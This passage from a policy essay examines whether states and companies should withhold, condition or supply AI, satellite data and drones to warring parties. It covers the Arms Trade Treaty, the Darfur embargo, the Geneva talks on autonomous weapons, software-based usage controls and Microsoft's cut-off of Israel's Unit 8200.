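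A government could exploit this confusion. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argues that a state can deny responsibility for what private companies do even when they act at its direction. MizarVision holds a certificate that suppliers to China's army need. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspects that such companies are also showing off, after an American raid to capture Venezuela's president caught Chinese intelligence by surprise. MizarVision was tracking American aircraft carriers well before the war, so it may simply have been advertising.

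The Space Review's *When the orbital layer is the kill chain* (2026) claims that China has shown it can wage proxy war entirely through space, partly on the grounds that Iran's weapons navigate by BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. The article gives no sources for its claims about China's role. BeiDou, like GPS, also broadcasts civilian signals that anyone can receive, so an army may use them without any support from China.

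A warring party that treats every publisher as a supplier has reasons to retaliate almost anywhere, including against its own newspapers, but if it ignores published data, foreign governments can easily help its opponents. The US government tried to reduce the supply at home by asking an American satellite company to withhold its pictures of the region. Bill Greer of Common Space, a non-profit satellite service, objected that Iran could still get Chinese data while the public lost a way to check what both sides said. *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties*, in the newsletter China in Space, predicted that the May sanctions would also have little effect. In July, according to the American officials, Iran was still getting images from Chinese sources.

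## Withhold, set conditions or supply: the policy dispute

States and companies that could supply AI to a warring party can deny it, supply it under conditions, or supply enough for the recipient to win or force a settlement quickly. The United States tried to deny Iran outside help in May 2026 by imposing sanctions on three Chinese satellite companies. The arguments for all three policies rest mostly on experience with supplying weapons and money. The main exception is Microsoft's 2025 decision to cut off an Israeli military unit, which involved AI services.

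### The three policies

Withholding supplies appeals to people who think that outside support prolongs wars. If both sides lose their suppliers, each bears more of the burden of fighting and has more reason to make a deal. The best evidence is Fearon and Laitin's sample of civil wars, where lost or missing foreign help contributed to more endings than new help did. Schwartz and colleagues want a treaty to limit drone transfers to countries in civil war. They think it would serve American interests, because the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement on exports of missiles and large drones, restricts American sales but not Chinese ones. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution institute, proposes in *AI-Powered Early Warning Systems and the Governance of Autonomous Surveillance Technologies* that African states license imports of AI surveillance tools. Licensing might restrain governments,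 but it would not stop smugglers who truck weapons to a paramilitary force.

The main objection to withholding AI is that denial rarely affects both sides equally. In 1991 the UN Security Council banned arms deliveries to the whole of Yugoslavia. Bosnian Serb forces inherited heavy weapons from the Yugoslav army, so the ban mostly hurt the Bosnian government during the war of 1992 to 1995. A ban on AI would favour the side that can write its own software or has a supplier willing to ignore the ban.

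Supplying AI under conditions fits the sceptics' view best. If politics and skill decide how long a war lasts, a supplier loses little by attaching rules to its AI, and those rules may still help protect civilians. Conditions also let a supplier correct a mistake, as the CIA could in Colombia while it held the key to the guided bombs. But they work only if the recipient needs the supplier and the supplier cares enough to enforce them.

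People who think AI support can shorten wars may prefer to supply a lot of it at once. Many of Ukraine's supporters argue that its allies sent tanks and long-range missiles too late, after Russia had dug in. The objection comes from Anderson's work, since a rival supplier may match the help before it has decided anything. Suppose a war would last another six years without help. A surge of support ends it within a year if it works, but if it fails, a rival matches it and the war lasts nine years. With a probability p of success, the expected length is:

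p × 1 + (1 − p) × 9 = 9 − 8p years

This is less than six only if p is above 37.5 per cent. A supplier can't know p in advance, and the recipient has an incentive to exaggerate it. A short war can also end terribly for the losers, as it did for the Armenians of Nagorno-Karabakh.

### What the law covers

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, is the main treaty on weapons transfers and has more than 110 parties. Under Article 6, a state must not authorise a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or its other treaty obligations. It must also refuse if it knows that the recipient would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes. For exports that Article 6 does not prohibit, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess the risk that the weapons would undermine peace or help someone commit serious violations of humanitarian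 or human rights law. The state must consider ways to reduce that risk, and refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains, a term the treaty does not define.

These rules apply to eight categories of weapons, from tanks to small arms, and in part to their ammunition and to parts from which the weapons can be assembled. Schwartz and colleagues want the treaty to cover drones explicitly, though they note that some people read it as already covering them implicitly. Software, data and services are not on the list. Some national laws go further. Under American rules, for example, companies need a licence to train foreign forces to use weapons.

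In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel because of the risk of serious violations of international humanitarian law. The Supreme Court later lifted the order but told ministers to reassess the exports. The Arms Trade Treaty does not cover data storage, such as the storage an Israeli military unit was buying from Microsoft in the Netherlands for intercepted phone calls.

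Many important suppliers have also stayed outside the treaty. None of the five states accused of arming Sudan's two sides had ratified it by 2025, and the United States withdrew its signature in 2019.

The law of state responsibility applies more widely because it does not depend on the kind of help, so software and coordinates can count. Under Article 16 of the rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible if it helps another state commit an unlawful act, knows the circumstances, and would itself break the law by doing the same thing. American officers' work for Iraq in 1988, when they knew Iraq was using poison gas, is close to what the rule describes. Lawyers disagree about whether knowledge is enough or the supplier must also intend to help with the unlawful act.

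Article 16 covers only help to states, so it does not apply to support for the RSF. A court would instead ask how far the supplier controlled the group. Even a strong claim may fail for lack of jurisdiction. Sudan sued the UAE at the International Court of Justice in March 2025, alleging complicity in genocide. The court dismissed the case that May because the UAE had not accepted its jurisdiction over such disputes.

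No treaty defines when a supplier becomes a party to a war. Most lawyers agree that selling or donating weapons is not enough. For intelligence, they usually ask how directly it feeds into particular attacks and how closely the two states coordinate. A monthly estimate of enemy strength would not make the supplier a party, but a stream of coordinates that the recipient fires at within minutes might well, especially if the supplier's officers help to choose the targets. If the supplier did become a party, the enemy could lawfully attack its soldiers and military sites, subject to the separate rules on when a state may use force at all. A company's engineers do not make their government a party unless they act on its behalf, but those who help to run particular strikes may lose their civilian protection while they do so.

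A supplier that approves each target to prevent unlawful strikes comes closest to taking part in the war. Setting general limits in advance is legally safer but prevents fewer unlawful strikes.

### The embargo on Darfur

In 2004 the UN Security Council banned arms supplies to non-governmental forces in Darfur, including the Janjaweed militias from which the RSF grew. In 2005 it extended the ban to all warring parties there, including the government. The ban also covers related technical training and assistance, so on paper it applies to more kinds of help than the Arms Trade Treaty.

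Suppliers and recipients have broken the UN arms embargo on Darfur for two decades. In its early years, UN experts reported that Sudan's government was flying weapons into the region, sometimes in aircraft painted white like the UN's own. In 2025 Amnesty International identified Chinese-made guided bombs in Darfur and concluded that the UAE had almost certainly re-exported them. Enforcement has been weak. The Security Council sanctioned four people in 2006 and nobody else until November 2024, when it added two generals from the Rapid Support Forces.

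The embargo also covers only Darfur. A state can sell drones to the army in Port Sudan without breaching the embargo until someone moves them to Darfur or uses them there. An Akinci drone that takes off elsewhere can easily reach Darfur. Since 2024, the UN's fact-finding mission has asked the Security Council to extend the embargo to the whole country. Even a nationwide embargo would not clearly apply to a foreign agency that sends coordinates, because the wording concerns arms and assistance in using them.

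### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva under a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to start work on international rules for autonomous weapons. Most wanted a binding agreement, but the meeting left that question open, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to American and Russian opposition. Turkey, whose drones have been used in several of the wars described here, had told an earlier session that the experts' text should not become the basis for a binding treaty, according to a United Nations transcript.

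The likely starting point is a report that government experts adopted on 4 September. It characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Most of the AI that outsiders are known to supply falls outside this definition, because a person still chooses the target. But Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the loose wording may cover sensors and analysis software that only feed data to an autonomous weapon. On that reading, a foreign image-analysis service could be part of a weapon system, and states might have to review its legality.

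Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, states would refrain from transferring autonomous weapons "that cannot be used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law). That clause may not survive. Austria complained in September that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

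Even if the clause survives, it concerns the weapon and not the buyer. A drone that a careful army could use lawfully would pass, even if the actual buyer bombs markets. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and warned that armed groups might acquire or modify such weapons. The experts' draft report of July 2026 contained no such ban.

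| What the supplier provides | Arms Trade Treaty | Darfur embargo | Geneva definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone whose pilot picks the target | Covered, on the usual reading | Covered | Not covered |
| Armed drone that can pick its own targets | Covered, on the usual reading | Covered | Covered |
| Guidance module sold separately | Only if it counts as a part for assembling a covered weapon | Probably covered | Perhaps, as a component |
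| Targeting software on the supplier's servers | Not covered | Arguable | Perhaps, if it feeds an autonomous weapon |
| Satellite coordinates | Not covered | Arguable | Perhaps, if they feed an autonomous weapon |
| Training for drone crews | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

### Conditions built into the software

Where the law does not apply, a supplier can write its conditions into the contract and build some of them into the product. The December 2025 draft suggests several controls for states to put on their own autonomous weapons, including a defined area, a maximum duration, a maximum number of attacks and a way to deactivate them. A supplier could put the same controls on weapons or software it exports.

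With revocable access, the software runs only while it holds a valid digital key, and the supplier issues a new one at intervals. If each key lasts 30 days and the supplier discovers an abuse on day 3, the recipient can carry on for 27 more days unless the supplier can also cancel the key remotely. Shorter intervals reduce this delay but make the software easier for an enemy to disable. With one-day keys, an enemy who jams the recipient's connection for two days disables the software.

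With a geographic limit, the software checks its position, or the target's, against a stored map and stops working outside permitted areas. This is simple to build, but false satellite signals can give the wrong position to a drone that relies on them. Usage logs record each proposed target, who approved it and when. Each entry can include a code calculated from the previous one, so that deleting a line from the middle can be detected. Logs cover only what passed through the software, and a recipient that keeps the machine offline does not have to send them.

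A supplier can also withhold updates, which works even after delivery. Suppose enemy countermeasures reduce the hit rate of an outdated guidance module by a tenth of its current value each month. A module that starts at 60 per cent falls to about 32 per cent after six months and 17 per cent after a year. But the hit rate falls only if the enemy adapts. The old version keeps working against villagers with no jammers, so withholding updates is least effective where civilians are most exposed.

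### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's terms of service forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry was breaking these terms. The *Guardian*'s report of 6 August on Unit 8200's recordings of Palestinians' phone calls then led the company to hire the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

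The investigators did not open the ministry's files, but they found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September the company disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, as its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025).

Revoking access was technically easy, but it came seven weeks after the article. According to the *Guardian* report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither the army nor Amazon commented. The cut-off therefore caused the unit some trouble and perhaps the loss of some AI tools, but it probably kept the data.

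Microsoft acted over surveillance and did not conclude that its technology had helped to kill anyone. It kept the ministry as a customer, and its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists software, cloud and AI services, including translation, that it still provides. The company promised stricter reviews before national-security contracts, a way for employees to report concerns anonymously, and a closer look at how it handles security clearances abroad, but none of these changes lets it inspect the files of an army it suspects of misuse. The clearance review may still be important, because an employee bound by a customer's secrecy rules may be unable to tell headquarters what the customer is doing.

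The case shows little about how conditions affect the length of a war. A ceasefire began in Gaza two weeks later, for other reasons.

### When conditions fail

A rival supplier can defeat a condition by serving the customer without it, as Amazon may have done here. If the large cloud companies had all applied the same terms, Unit 8200 would have had only its own servers to fall back on. But a customer that expects restrictions can negotiate a contract that prevents them. The *Guardian* reported in October 2025 that Israel's contract with Google and Amazon bars the companies from suspending its access to their services, even for uses that break their normal terms.

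Conditions also fail once the recipient can copy the tool. The recipient's programmers can then remove the limits, or start instead from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and adapt without further dealings with the developer. Only controls on chips and satellite data then remain, and chip controls can be evaded. Russia's V2U drone, for example, uses American chips that Russia was not supposed to obtain.

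The supplier may also not want to enforce its conditions. If the UAE did arm the RSF, it had enough evidence from El Geneina to stop before El Fasher, but it didn't stop. A company could lose the contract by enforcing its conditions, and its home government may want the recipient to win. One remedy is to deposit the usage logs with an outside body that opens them after a credible allegation, so that the supplier alone can't decide whether to look. An army at war would agree to this only if it badly needed the software and couldn't get it elsewhere.
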